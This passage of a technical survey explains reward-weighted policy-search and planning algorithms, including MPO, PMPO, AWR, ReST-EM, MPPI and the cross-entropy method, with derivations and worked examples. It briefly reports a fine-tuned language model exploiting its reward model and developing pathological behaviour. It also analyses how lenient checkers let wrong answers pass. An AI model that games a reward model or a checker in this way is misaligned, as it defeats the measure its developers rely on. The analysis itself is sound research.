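- Replacing the automatic KL limit with a hand-set entropy bonus worked well only after tuning for each task.
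- Using one sampled action per state in that last version, instead of several, gave the worst result of all the versions that reused old data.

The largest gain was on a parkour course for the two-legged walker, where MPO learned a policy as good as PPO's in about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, since MPO also reuses old data through a learned Q-function. Other algorithms with a learned Q-function also used much less data than PPO on the control suite, so data reuse probably explains much of the difference.

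MPO did less well on a small set of Atari games. It matched the best earlier algorithm on Pong and came close on Tennis, but scored 361 on Breakout against 748, and 10,317 on Q*bert against 23,784. It used the same KL limits as on the robot tasks.

The follow-up's tests give more direct evidence about the M-step limits. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, removing the limits made learning unstable and considerably lowered final performance, while the tightest of three limits on the mean gave the best result. On a parkour course with walls, a loose limit lowered performance and a very tight one slowed learning. The follow-up algorithm learned three parkour tasks with the same settings on a single workstation, whereas earlier work had used 32 to 128 parallel simulations.

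Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tried weights that depend only on an action's rank among the samples, and noticed no difference from exponential weights. They preferred exponential weights because these let the algorithm compute the temperature from a limit on the KL divergence.

### Comparison with TRPO and PPO

TRPO improves the policy in one step by adjusting its parameters to raise the expected advantage while limiting the average of KL(π_old‖π_new). The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) compares an action's value with the policy's average value in that state. The form of PPO closest to MPO replaces the hard limit on KL with a penalty.

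Song and colleagues match TRPO's KL limit to the one in MPO's E-step, while the December 2018 follow-up compares it to the one in the M-step. Both comparisons are partly right. TRPO maximises expected advantage under its limit, as the E-step does, but the limit applies to the fitted policy and its KL divergence has the same order of arguments as the M-step's.

The important difference lies in how the algorithms fit the policy. Suppose we compute MPO's improved distribution q ∝ π_old exp(A/η), but fit the policy by minimising KL(π_θ‖q) instead of KL(q‖π_θ). Substituting q gives

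KL(π_θ‖q) = KL(π_θ‖π_old) − E_{π_θ}[A]/η + constant.

Minimising this is the same as maximising E_{π_θ}[A] − η KL(π_θ‖π_old), a penalised objective much like PPO's in which the intermediate distribution q no longer appears. Song and colleagues use this argument to show that the supervised policy update algorithm is closer to PPO than to MPO, although, like MPO, it first computes an improved distribution.

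MPO keeps the two stages separate by using the KL divergence in the order KL(q‖π_θ). The samples and their weights stay constant while the network trains, so the M-step is ordinary supervised learning. This order also causes the averaging problem from the earlier Gaussian examples, which the M-step limit slows but does not prevent.

### V-MPO: learning from fresh trials

Q is difficult to learn when one agent has to handle many tasks with images as input. V-MPO, the version by Song and colleagues, learns only a state value V(s), and estimates the advantage of each action from what happened next:

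A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t).

V cannot score actions the agent did not take, so each state in the batch has only one action. V-MPO therefore normalises its weights exp(A/η) over the whole batch, and it learns mostly from recent trajectories of the current policy.

This brings back some of the bias toward lucky outcomes that MPO avoids, because the rewards over the next n steps go into the exponent without averaging. The term V(s_{t+n}) averages only over the randomness after those steps. Errors in V can also give a state too much or too little influence. If V is too low for some state, all actions taken there seem better than average and get large weights.

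V-MPO discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages before computing the weights. Song and colleagues found that this improved learning substantially. Equal weights on the top half already have a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from equal weights on the full batch. The temperature calculation does not include this divergence because it uses only the remaining samples, so a typical budget of 0.1 nats allows a divergence of up to 0.79 nats from the full batch. The M-step limit, which uses all the states in the batch, therefore has to keep the policy close to the old one.

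Without the M-step limit, a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joint angles learned poorly on a task where it had to use camera images to run and jump over gaps. Song and colleagues also mention that earlier attempts to train neural networks with REPS, which has no such limit, often got stuck in local optima.

The V-MPO paper trained single agents on 57 Atari games at once and compared them with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method that adjusted its settings during training. All 24 V-MPO runs, each with different fixed settings, beat the best IMPALA run. V-MPO scored higher than IMPALA on 41 games, lower on 13 and the same on 3, including Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where both scored zero.

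The game-by-game scores come from 11.4 billion frames of data, or 200 million per game. On a humanoid running task, V-MPO reached higher final returns than MPO, but MPO needed far fewer trials.

### PMPO: accepted and rejected samples

MPO weights every sample positively, so a bad action can lose probability only when other actions gain it. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to learn directly from failures. The resulting algorithm, preference-based MPO (PMPO), needs only an "accepted" or "rejected" label for each sample. These labels can come from people, or from ranking samples by a reward model or a learned Q-function.

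Let π_i be the policy that produced the samples, and let p(rejected|y) be the probability that an output y is rejected. The E-step distribution is then

q(y) ∝ π_i(y) [1 − p(rejected|y)].

Putting this into the M-step objective gives two terms. One lowers the log-likelihood of rejected samples. The other is the expectation of log π_θ under π_i, which equals −KL(π_i‖π_θ) plus a constant. A KL penalty therefore appears without anyone adding it by hand. With accepted samples included, PMPO maximises

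α E_accepted[log π_θ] − (1 − α) E_rejected[log π_θ] − β KL(π_i‖π_θ).

The penalty is necessary because rejected samples have negative weights, which can leave the objective without a maximum, as in the relative payoff procedure. How large β must be follows from a short calculation. Suppose half of the samples are accepted, and let a(y) and r(y) be the distributions of accepted and rejected outputs, so that π_i = (a + r)/2. Up to a constant, the objective is then

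Σ_y [c·a(y) − (1 − c)·r(y)] log π_θ(y), where c = α + β/2.

If c = 1, the rejected term disappears and the best policy is the distribution of accepted outputs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 to learn from accepted samples alone, and α = 0 and β = 2 to learn from rejected samples alone. Both settings give c = 1, so they have the same ideal solution and differ only in how they estimate it. To learn from both kinds of sample, they used α = β = 0.5, which gives c = 0.75. An output that is rejected more than three times as often as it is accepted then has a negative coefficient, and the objective pushes its probability towards zero without limit.

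In the control experiments, the policy proposed four actions per state, and the two with the highest Q counted as accepted. All three versions of PMPO matched or outperformed MPO. When learning only from rejected actions, PMPO needed β above 1, and without a penalty it could quickly collapse. This agrees with the formula, since at β = 1 every output with more rejections than acceptances has a negative coefficient.

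Rejected samples helped most in a robot stacking task with a fixed data set of 140,000 episodes, many of them bad. Imitating all the data gave an average reward of 24. Adding the accepted samples from the first 40,000 episodes raised this to 26, adding the rejected ones raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the data set to make the effect strong and expect a smaller one in more natural settings.

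Abdolmaleki and colleagues also used PMPO to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model generated four responses to each prompt, and the best two were selected using a reward model trained on human preferences. Learning from both the selected and the rejected responses raised the proxy reward fastest, but it also led the policy to exploit the reward model soonest. Partway through training, the policy developed what they call "a pathological behaviour", and its win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell.

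The extra push against rejected outputs at c = 0.75 may have contributed to this, but the experiment does not test it. The KL penalty could not limit the policy's total movement either, because PMPO measures the KL from the policy that produced the latest samples, and that policy was updated at regular intervals in this experiment.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) groups PMPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) among methods for pairwise feedback. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. PMPO does not need pairs, so it can also use a prompt for which every response failed. On the Gemma task, where pairs were available, PMPO was competitive with DPO. On control tasks with Gaussian policies, DPO needed such strong regularisation that it learned slowly and ended with worse policies.

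## Weighted imitation of stored data and of language-model outputs

The algorithms described so far mostly collect new samples after each update. When trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, an algorithm may have to learn from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or an archive of robot episodes. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. Let μ(a|s) be the behaviour policy, meaning the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. Weighted imitation tilts μ,

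q(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/η),

and fits a new policy to the result. An action that never occurs in the data has μ = 0, so it gets no probability, however high its estimated value. Errors in the value estimate therefore matter chiefly at recorded actions.

Algorithms that search over all actions lack this protection. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) explains that, on fixed data, algorithms such as MPO can exploit errors in the Q-function because no new trials correct them. Suppose that in one state the data contain two actions equally often, and Q correctly values them at 1 and 2. A third action is worthless and does not appear in the data, but Q values it at 10 and the policy network gives it a probability of 1%. Sampling actions from the network and tilting at η = 1 raises the third action's probability to 98%. Tilting the data instead gives the recorded actions probabilities of 27%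 and 73%, and the third action 0%.

The refit can weaken this protection, since a Gaussian fitted to two recorded actions may put most of its probability on unrecorded actions between them. An overestimate at a recorded action is still magnified.

Repeated tilts compound when each update draws fresh samples. With stored samples and fixed advantage estimates, every pass starts from μ and arrives at the same q. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist et al., 2023) describes methods of this kind as simple and stable, but notes that their final performance can be limited.

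### Advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression had worked poorly with neural networks. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, modified it into an algorithm (AWR) that consists of two ordinary regressions. The first fits a value function V(s) to the recorded returns. The second fits the policy to the recorded actions with weights

w = exp((R − V(s))/η),

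where R is the return from that action onwards.

The derivation starts from the improvement over the behaviour policy. For any new policy π,

E_π[R] − E_μ[R] = E_π[Σ_t γᵗ A(s_t, a_t)],

where A is the advantage under μ. This holds because A(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) on average, and all the V terms cancel in the sum except the first. The right-hand side depends on which states π visits, which the data do not show. Peng and colleagues substitute the states that μ visited, which is accurate only while π stays close to μ, and so they add a limit on KL(π‖μ). Solving the constrained problem gives the tilt above.

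The exact solution also divides each weight by Z(s) = E_μ[exp(A/η)]. AWR omits this division, so states whose actions differ more in value count for more in the fit. For a state with two equally common actions, Z is 1.5 if the advantages are η and −η, and 10.1 if they are 3η and −3η, so a state of the second kind has 6.5 times the influence of one of the first. Without the baseline V, the imbalance would be far worse, because each weight would also include the factor exp(V(s)/η). In the experiments, removing the baseline noticeably lowered performance.

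Peng and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 0.05 on every task, which is simpler than solving a dual problem but makes the update depend on the reward scale again. When AWR runs online, μ is the mixture of past policies represented in a replay buffer of 50,000 samples. Larger buffers made learning steadier but slower, since each update reweights a distribution that changes less.

On a simulated two-legged walker, AWR reached an average return of 5,813 over five runs. Reward-weighted regression reached 406, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong algorithm with a learned Q-function, reached 5,805. On the harder humanoid task, AWR reached 4,996 and SAC reached 8,048. Peng and colleagues then trained AWR on fixed datasets of a million time steps, each recorded from a SAC-trained policy. AWR matched or beat the policies that produced the data. This was a favourable test because a trained policy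 takes mostly good actions and plain imitation already does fairly well.

### What clipping does to an outlier

Exponential weights occasionally become very large and destabilise training. Peng and colleagues therefore cap each weight at 20. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) instead clips the exponent to between −10 and 5, which caps the weight at about 148.

Take 100 recorded actions, of which 99 have an advantage of zero and one has an estimated advantage of 10η.

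| Rule | Outlier's share of the weight | Effective sample size | KL from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 99.6% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Exponent at most 5 | 60% | 2.8 | 2.09 |
| Weight at most 20 | 17% | 28 | 0.33 |

Once an action's weight reaches the cap, overestimating its advantage further has no effect, so an advantage of 1,000η would give the same last two rows. The cap protects less against common errors. If ten of the 100 actions had this overestimate, they would receive 69% of the weight even with a cap of 20.

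Clipping also limits the weight of real successes. The weight reaches the cap of 20 at an advantage of about 3η, which is 0.15 at Peng and colleagues' temperature, and all samples with larger advantages count equally. If many advantages exceed this value, the exponential rule behaves much like a filter.

### Replacing returns with a learned value

AWR puts observed returns in the exponent, so it favours lucky outcomes. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Critic Regularized Regression* with two options, a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and a safe option that always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the data come from the gamble. They point out that AWR prefers the gamble at every temperature η, which follows because the odds in its favour, exp(−0.9/η) + exp(0.1/η), never fall below 1.38. With accurate action values in the exponent, the safe option gets more total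 weight at any temperature below about 0.58. At higher temperatures the gamble still gets more because it is twice as common in the data.

Critic regularized regression (CRR) learns a Q-function and estimates the advantage A of a recorded action as Q(s, a) minus the average Q of several actions sampled from the current policy. It weights the action either by exp(A/η), capped at 20, or by a binary rule that keeps only actions with positive advantage. Wang and colleagues, who introduced CRR, describe advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), which appeared at about the same time, as equivalent to the exponential version.

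D4PG learns the same kind of Q-function as CRR but trains its policy to maximise Q directly. On the cart-pole swing-up task, D4PG scored 855, about the same as binary CRR. On the humanoid run task, D4PG scored 1, plain imitation 382 and exponential CRR 586. The argument about unrecorded actions predicts this pattern, because data can cover a cart's possible actions but only a tiny part of a humanoid's. The algorithms used different network sizes, so the policy objective may not explain the whole gap.

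The binary rule did better than the exponential one on several easy tasks, where it removed poor actions more thoroughly. On the humanoid task it kept only 10% to 12% of the actions and scored 412. Wang and colleagues suspect this left too little data to learn from.

Unrecorded actions can still cause errors in CRR, because the training target for Q includes the value of the policy's own next action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this by using only recorded actions. It fits V(s) with a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 1, ordinary regression gives V = 0.5, while a penalty nine times larger for underestimates gives V = 0.9. As this ratio grows, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. IQL then extracts a policy with AWR's weights.

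### Three ways to extract a policy

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested whether AWR's weights make good use of a value function. They held the value function fixed and compared three ways of turning it into a policy:

- AWR.
- DDPG+BC, which trains the policy to maximise Q(s, a) at its own mean action, plus a bonus for assigning high likelihood to the recorded actions.
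- SfBC, which imitates the data without weights, samples several actions from the result and takes the one with the highest Q.

The study used 15,488 training runs across eight environments, with two value-learning methods in each. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. The gaps were largest on data collected by exploratory policies, because that data contains many poor actions. On a walking task with such data, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99.

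Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, AWR can only average recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can follow the gradient of Q to a better action nearby. Second, AWR has a small effective sample size at low temperatures, and it overfitted badly on a dataset of 100,000 steps. Third, all of AWR's weights are positive, so if every recorded state is unique, a flexible network can raise the likelihood of every recorded action, good or bad, and imitate the data as if there were no weights.

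Park and colleagues recommend always using DDPG+BC, but their evidence does not fully support that advice for anyone who distrusts the reward. Their experiments measured performance on the reward that the designers intended, and they tuned the strength of imitation separately for each amount of data. DDPG+BC benefited here from being able to depart from the recorded actions, but this would also let it exploit an error in Q.

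A second set of experiments showed a limit that offline methods share. Park and colleagues took policies trained offline, trained them further with new trials, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many environments, errors barely changed on recorded states but fell on states that the policy visited. So the policies had often learned about as much as they could on the recorded states, and failed when they reached unfamiliar ones.

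### Filtering as an E-step

For a language model, the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and the policy p(y|x) is the model. Often the only reward is whether the answer passes a check, so that r(x, y) is 1 or 0. With f(R) = R, the E-step becomes

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) r(x, y).

Failed answers get zero weight, and passing answers keep their relative probabilities. We can sample from q by sampling from the model and discarding the failed answers. The M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining answers.

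Exponential weighting gives failed answers less weight, whereas filtering discards them. At η = 1, a passing answer counts 2.7 times as much as a failed one, so if 20% of answers pass, they receive 40% of the weight. As η approaches zero, the weight on failed answers vanishes and the method becomes equivalent to filtering.

The filter has no temperature or budget. The pass rate alone determines how far it moves the distribution, so KL(q‖p) = −log(pass rate). This is 0.69 nats for a prompt where half the answers pass and 4.6 nats where one in a hundred does. If fine-tuning reproduced q exactly, a second round would change nothing, because every answer from q already passes. Further rounds help only because fine-tuning is inexact and because a better model may solve problems for which the first batch contained no correct answer.

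### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested this loop on Google's PaLM 2 models and called it ReST-EM. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. They checked the mathematics solutions by comparing final answers and the programs by running test cases.

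Easy problems would otherwise supply many more passing solutions than hard ones, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem. They also restarted fine-tuning from the original model in every round, using the improved model only to generate the next batch. This keeps the final model closer to the reference policy. Restarting gave similar results to continuing from the previous round's model on APPS, but clearly better ones on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training.

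Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 6.3 percentage points for the larger model and 5.9 for the smaller one. On APPS the gains were 6.4 and 5.6 points. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution per question. With a majority vote over 64 attempts per question, the fine-tuned larger model got 48.8% of MATH questions right, against 44.0% for the original, so the loop did more than make the model repeat its most frequent answers.

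Accuracy on the training problems rose with each round, but on new MATH problems most of the gain came from the first round, and on APPS the second round made results worse. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a small set of problems. On MATH, three rounds still did better than one round with three times as many samples, reaching 41.9% compared with 40.3%.

These figures come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about the gains to expect from current ones. The EM view is still in use, and Xu's 2025 method for reasoning models starts from the same derivation.

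### False passes in the kept set

The derivation treats the check as the true reward, but faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and test cases can miss a bug. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues tried an earlier technique that shows the model the correct answer and asks for a solution that leads to it. The technique substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

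Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right and all of them pass, and that 5% of the wrong ones pass too. Of every 100 answers, the filter keeps 20 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so one sixth of the kept set is wrong. The same checker does much worse on hard problems:

| Right answers before filtering | Wrong answers in the kept set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

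A limit on solutions per problem makes this worse, because it removes answers mainly from easy problems. For example, if a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, and we draw 32 samples for each, about 6% of the kept answers are wrong on average. Keeping at most ten answers per problem raises this to about 14%.

Whether later rounds of filtering remove the remaining wrong answers depends on the kind of error the checker makes. In the 20% example, a model that reproduces the kept set exactly is right five times out of six. If the checker accepts wrong answers at random, a second round of filtering cuts the share of wrong answers to 1%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, such as programs that fail only on an empty input, every answer now passes and the share stays at one sixth. The pass rate has then risen from 24% to 100%, but true accuracy only from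 20% to 83%.

### When imitating successes makes a policy worse

Some algorithms extend filtering to many goals at once. They label each stored trajectory with an outcome it reached, so that every trajectory counts as a success for some goal, and train a policy π(a|s, e) to imitate the actions that led to outcome e. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) that this method can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and that repeating it can make the policy even worse.

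Their proof splits the procedure into two steps. Let β(a|s, e) be the old policy for goal e. Pooling the data averages the old policies over goals, which gives β(a|s). By Bayes' rule, imitating the trajectories that reached e then gives

π(a|s, e) ∝ β(a|s) Q(s, a, e),

where Q(s, a, e) is proportional to the probability of reaching e after action a. The second step is the reward-weighted update and always improves on β(a|s). But β(a|s) may be much worse at goal e than the old policy for that goal.

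For example, suppose action 1 leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to outcome 2, and action 2 has the reverse probabilities. The old policy chooses the better action for each goal 90% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time. With both goals equally common, the pooled data contain each action half the time. Imitating successes gives the better action a probability of only 0.6, and the success rate falls to 52%. The calculation is exact, so more data or a larger network would not help, and the success rate stays at 52% in further rounds.

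EM policy search avoids this problem because it has only one goal, so there are no others to average over. Eysenbach and colleagues show that it is the special case with two outcomes, success and failure, in which the policy always aims for success while collecting data. In the example, aiming only for outcome 1 raises the probability of action 1 from 0.90 to 0.93, and further rounds move it towards 1. ReST-EM also avoids the problem, because it always aims for a passing answer and each prompt is a separate state.

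For several goals, they propose training a second policy to imitate the pooled data without goals, then multiplying the old policy by the ratio of the first imitation policy to the second. In the example this also gives 0.93. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement from the correction was only 3%. It rose to 149% when they made some actions much more common than others, and to 62% when they made some goals much more common. The size of the failure therefore depends on how unbalanced the data are.

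AWR's replay buffer can cause a similar loss even with only one goal. Suppose half the buffer comes from an old policy that chose the better of two actions 10% of the time, and half from the current policy, which chooses it 90% of the time. The better action then makes up 50% of the buffer. If it gets three times the weight of the other action, the new policy chooses it 75% of the time, which is better than the buffer's 50% but worse than the current policy's 90%.

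## Planning by weighted samples: path integral control and the cross-entropy method

A planner can also use the loop of sampling, weighting and refitting to make one decision at a time, without training a policy. It samples sequences of actions, simulates each from the current state, and refits a distribution over sequences to the weighted samples. Control engineers call the actions controls and minimise a cost J, which here equals −R.

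### Model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again. At every time step it goes through four stages:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model of the dynamics to find a sequence of H controls, u = (u_1, …, u_H), with a low total cost.
3. Apply only the first control, u_1.
4. Return to the first stage.

H is the planning horizon. If a drone's controller runs 50 times a second, a horizon of 100 steps covers two seconds of flight. Each plan is a fixed list of controls, but replanning lets the controller respond to surprises. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next plan starts from its new position. A terminal cost on the last simulated state can approximate the cost of what happens beyond the horizon.

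Two consecutive planning problems share all their controls except the first of the earlier problem and the last of the later one, so a planner can use its previous solution as a warm start for the next search. As Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, the planner deletes the control it has just applied, moves the others one place earlier, and fills the last place with a copy of its neighbour or a default value.

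When the model and the cost are smooth, the controller can search with gradients. A foot striking the floor or a penalty for hitting a wall makes gradients unreliable or undefined, but a sampling planner only needs to simulate a sequence of controls and add up its cost. The simplest sampling planner is random shooting, which samples many sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost. Honda (2025) explains in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that this wastes most of the samples, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of controls. If a good plan requires every control to fall in the best tenth of its range, one sample in 10 is good when there is one control, but only one in 10 billion is good when there are ten.

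### The MPPI update

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replaces the choice of a single best sample with a weighted average. Let p_μ be a Gaussian over control sequences, with the current plan μ as its mean and a fixed covariance Σ. The exponential tilt of this Gaussian is

q(u) ∝ p_μ(u) exp(−J(u)/η).

MPPI looks for the Gaussian with the same covariance that minimises KL(q‖p_μ′). The only part of this divergence that depends on μ′ is

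½ E_q[(u − μ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ′)].

Setting its derivative to zero gives μ′ = E_q[u]. With N sequences sampled from p_μ, the update is

μ′ = Σ_i w_i u_i, where w_i = exp(−J(u_i)/η)/Σ_j exp(−J(u_j)/η).

Each sequence has one weight, which applies to all of its controls. For a single Gaussian, the weighted mean and weighted covariance solve the problem of fitting both parameters exactly in one step, although Honda writes that fitting the covariance as well would require repeated refits. MPPI holds Σ fixed so that the planner keeps exploring with the same amount of noise.

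Suppose the plan consists of one control with cost J(u) = (u − 2)², and the sampler has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four samples and a temperature of 2 give the following weights:

| Control | Cost | exp(−J/2), relative to the best | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 12.25 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 0.050 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.368 | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 70.4% |

The new mean is 1.17, and its cost is 0.70, down from 4. The best of the four samples has a cost of 0.25, so a planner that used it alone would have done better this time. The average depends less on any single sample, which matters more when a plan has hundreds of controls and no sample has good values for all of them.

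With infinitely many samples, the same update would give a mean of exactly 1. The temperature affects both this exact answer and the quality of the estimate:

| Temperature | New mean from four samples | Exact new mean | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 3.8 |

### The proof that MPPI is expectation-maximization

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab proved in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization* (June 2026) that the exact MPPI update is an iteration of EM. They use the same setup as was used earlier for policy search. The control sequence is the latent variable, and the probability of success is exp(−(J(u) − J*)/η), where J* is the lowest possible cost.

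The E-step gives the tilted distribution q, and the M-step fits the Gaussian to it, which gives μ′ = E_q[u]. By the general EM argument, each update raises

ℓ(μ) = log E[exp(−J(u)/η)], with u drawn from p_μ,

unless μ is already a stationary point, where the gradient of ℓ is zero. Any point to which the updates converge is a stationary point, though not necessarily the global maximum. The main condition on J is that the cost grows without limit as the controls become very large. Neither J nor the dynamics has to be differentiable, so the result covers collisions and contact.

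The proof also gives a minimum size for the improvement. For a Gaussian with fixed covariance, one line of it reduces to

ℓ(μ′) − ℓ(μ) ≥ ½ (μ′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ′ − μ).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the new and old Gaussians, so this is the same guarantee that Dayan and Hinton's argument gave for the relative payoff procedure. In the one-control example, moving the mean from 0 to 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and ℓ rises by 0.75.

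Near a solution, each exact update multiplies the remaining error by Cov_q(u) Σ⁻¹, the covariance of the tilted distribution relative to the sampler's. In the example this factor is 1/2, so exact updates move the mean to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A lower temperature narrows the tilted distribution, which makes exact updates converge faster but leaves fewer effective samples.

With N samples, the improvement holds only up to an extra error proportional to 1/√N, so halving this error takes four times as many samples. An unlucky batch can make the plan worse. The theorem also covers only repeated updates on one planning problem. Once the controller applies a control, the state changes and so does J, and Wang and colleagues leave open how the full replanning loop behaves.

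### The same update as a gradient step

In March 2026 the same three researchers had published another derivation. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, start from the function F(μ) = −η ℓ(μ), whose gradient is

∇F(μ) = −η Σ⁻¹ (E_q[u] − μ).

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking a step. With the matrix Σ/η and a step size of 1, the new mean is

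μ − (Σ/η) ∇F(μ) = E_q[u],

which is the MPPI update. In the one-control example, the gradient at μ = 0 is −2 and Σ/η is 1/2, so the step again leads to 1. MPPI thus follows the gradient of a smoothed cost, although J itself may have no gradient. The derivation also suggests using step sizes other than 1, and stopping the updates when the gradient becomes small.

Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee that F falls at a step size of 1 if the sampler's smallest variance is at least D²/12, where D is the largest distance between two allowed control sequences. For one control between −1 and 1, this means a standard deviation of at least 0.58. For a plan of 20 such controls, it means at least 2.6, which is more than the full width of each control's allowed range.

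The June proof has no such condition, and a short argument shows that the gradient reading does not need it either. After rescaling by Σ/η, the curvature of F is

I − Σ^(−1/2) Cov_q(u) Σ^(−1/2).

A covariance is never negative, so this curvature is at most 1 in every direction. This upper bound alone guarantees descent for every step size below 2. Fazlyab and colleagues need the width condition because they bound the absolute value of the curvature. That value can be large when q has two distant clumps, but the curvature is then negative and does not prevent descent.

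They also measured the effect of repeating the update. The task was to steer a simulated car at constant speed through a field of obstacles, using 1,024 samples per update. Log-MPPI is a variant that makes one update per step and samples from a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Planner | Average cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI, 1 update per step | 26.14 | 16.8 s |
| Log-MPPI | 24.3 | 17.1 s |
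| MPPI, 5 updates per step | 23.98 | 34.4 s |
| MPPI, 10 updates per step | 23.85 | 47.8 s |

Going from five updates to ten helped little. Changing the sampling distribution gave about 80% of the gain from ten updates and took almost no extra time. The averages come from only three random seeds, so the small differences between the last three rows may not be reliable.

### Two ways round an obstacle

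MPPI has the same averaging problem as weighted maximum likelihood, so a car that could pass an obstacle on either side may head straight for it. This does little harm far from the obstacle, since the car can go straight for a while on either route. Honda explains that the two groups of plans usually reduce to one as the robot approaches, because chance favors one side. The planner therefore selects a side late, which can be dangerous when there is little time to react.

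Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab's EM derivation allows other sampling distributions, and they tested a mixture of two Gaussians on the constant-speed car. With one update per step, the planner rejected 56% of the sampled trajectories with a single Gaussian and 51% with the mixture. With five updates per step, it rejected 46% with either distribution.

In a second test, an obstacle grew while the planner was running. Both planners at first favoured passing on the right. The mixture kept some probability on the left and switched when the right-hand route became worse, while the single Gaussian stayed on the right.

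### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method (CEM) in the late 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events, such as the breakdown of a reliable network. Suppose we want the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 4. Only about one sample in 32,000 does, so a direct estimate needs a very large number of samples. A better approach is to draw samples from a distribution that often produces values above 4, then weight each sample by the ratio of the original density to the new one.

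The ideal distribution q for this is the original one restricted to the rare event. The method approximates q with the member p_θ of a convenient family that minimises KL(q‖p_θ). This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy −E_q[log p_θ], which gives the method its name.

The first batch may contain no sample that reaches the event, so the method approaches it in stages. It takes the top tenth of the samples, which begins at 1.28, and moves the Gaussian's mean to their average, 1.75. The top tenth of the second batch begins at 3.04. After correcting for the change of distribution, the method moves the mean to 3.32. About a quarter of the third batch exceeds 4.

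To optimise a plan instead, the algorithm treats a low cost as the rare event and keeps lowering the threshold, without the density correction. One round consists of four steps:

1. Sample N control sequences from the current Gaussian.
2. Rank them by cost.
3. Keep the best ρN, the elites, where ρ is the elite fraction.
4. Set the new mean and covariance to those of the elites.

With ρ = 1/2, the elites among the four controls in the MPPI example are 0.5 and 1.5, so the new mean is 1 and the new standard deviation is 0.5.

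### What selection costs in KL divergence

Let c be the cost that a fraction ρ of the samples from p stays at or below. Selection gives

q(u) = p(u)/ρ if J(u) ≤ c, and 0 otherwise.

The ratio q/p equals 1/ρ everywhere in the selected set, so

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)] = log(1/ρ).

This is 0.69 nats for ρ = 1/2, 2.3 nats for ρ = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for ρ = 0.01. The same formula applies to filtered language-model answers, with the pass rate in place of ρ. In CEM, however, the user fixes ρ and the threshold adjusts to it.

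Selection also gives the largest effective sample size possible for its KL divergence, since its effective sample size is exactly ρN, which equals the upper limit of N exp(−KL). Exponential weights with the same divergence generally have a smaller effective sample size, but they achieve the lowest expected cost of any distribution within that divergence.

CEM uses only the order of the costs, so squaring them all or measuring them in other units doesn't change the result. If the control −1.5 had a cost of 1,000 instead of 12.25, the elites would be the same. The drawback, as with the KL budget in REPS, is that CEM selects just as strictly when the costs differ only by noise.

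With exact expectations, the refitted Gaussian stays at least as close to the old one as the elites do. Matching the mean and covariance splits the divergence into two parts,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖fit) + KL(fit‖p),

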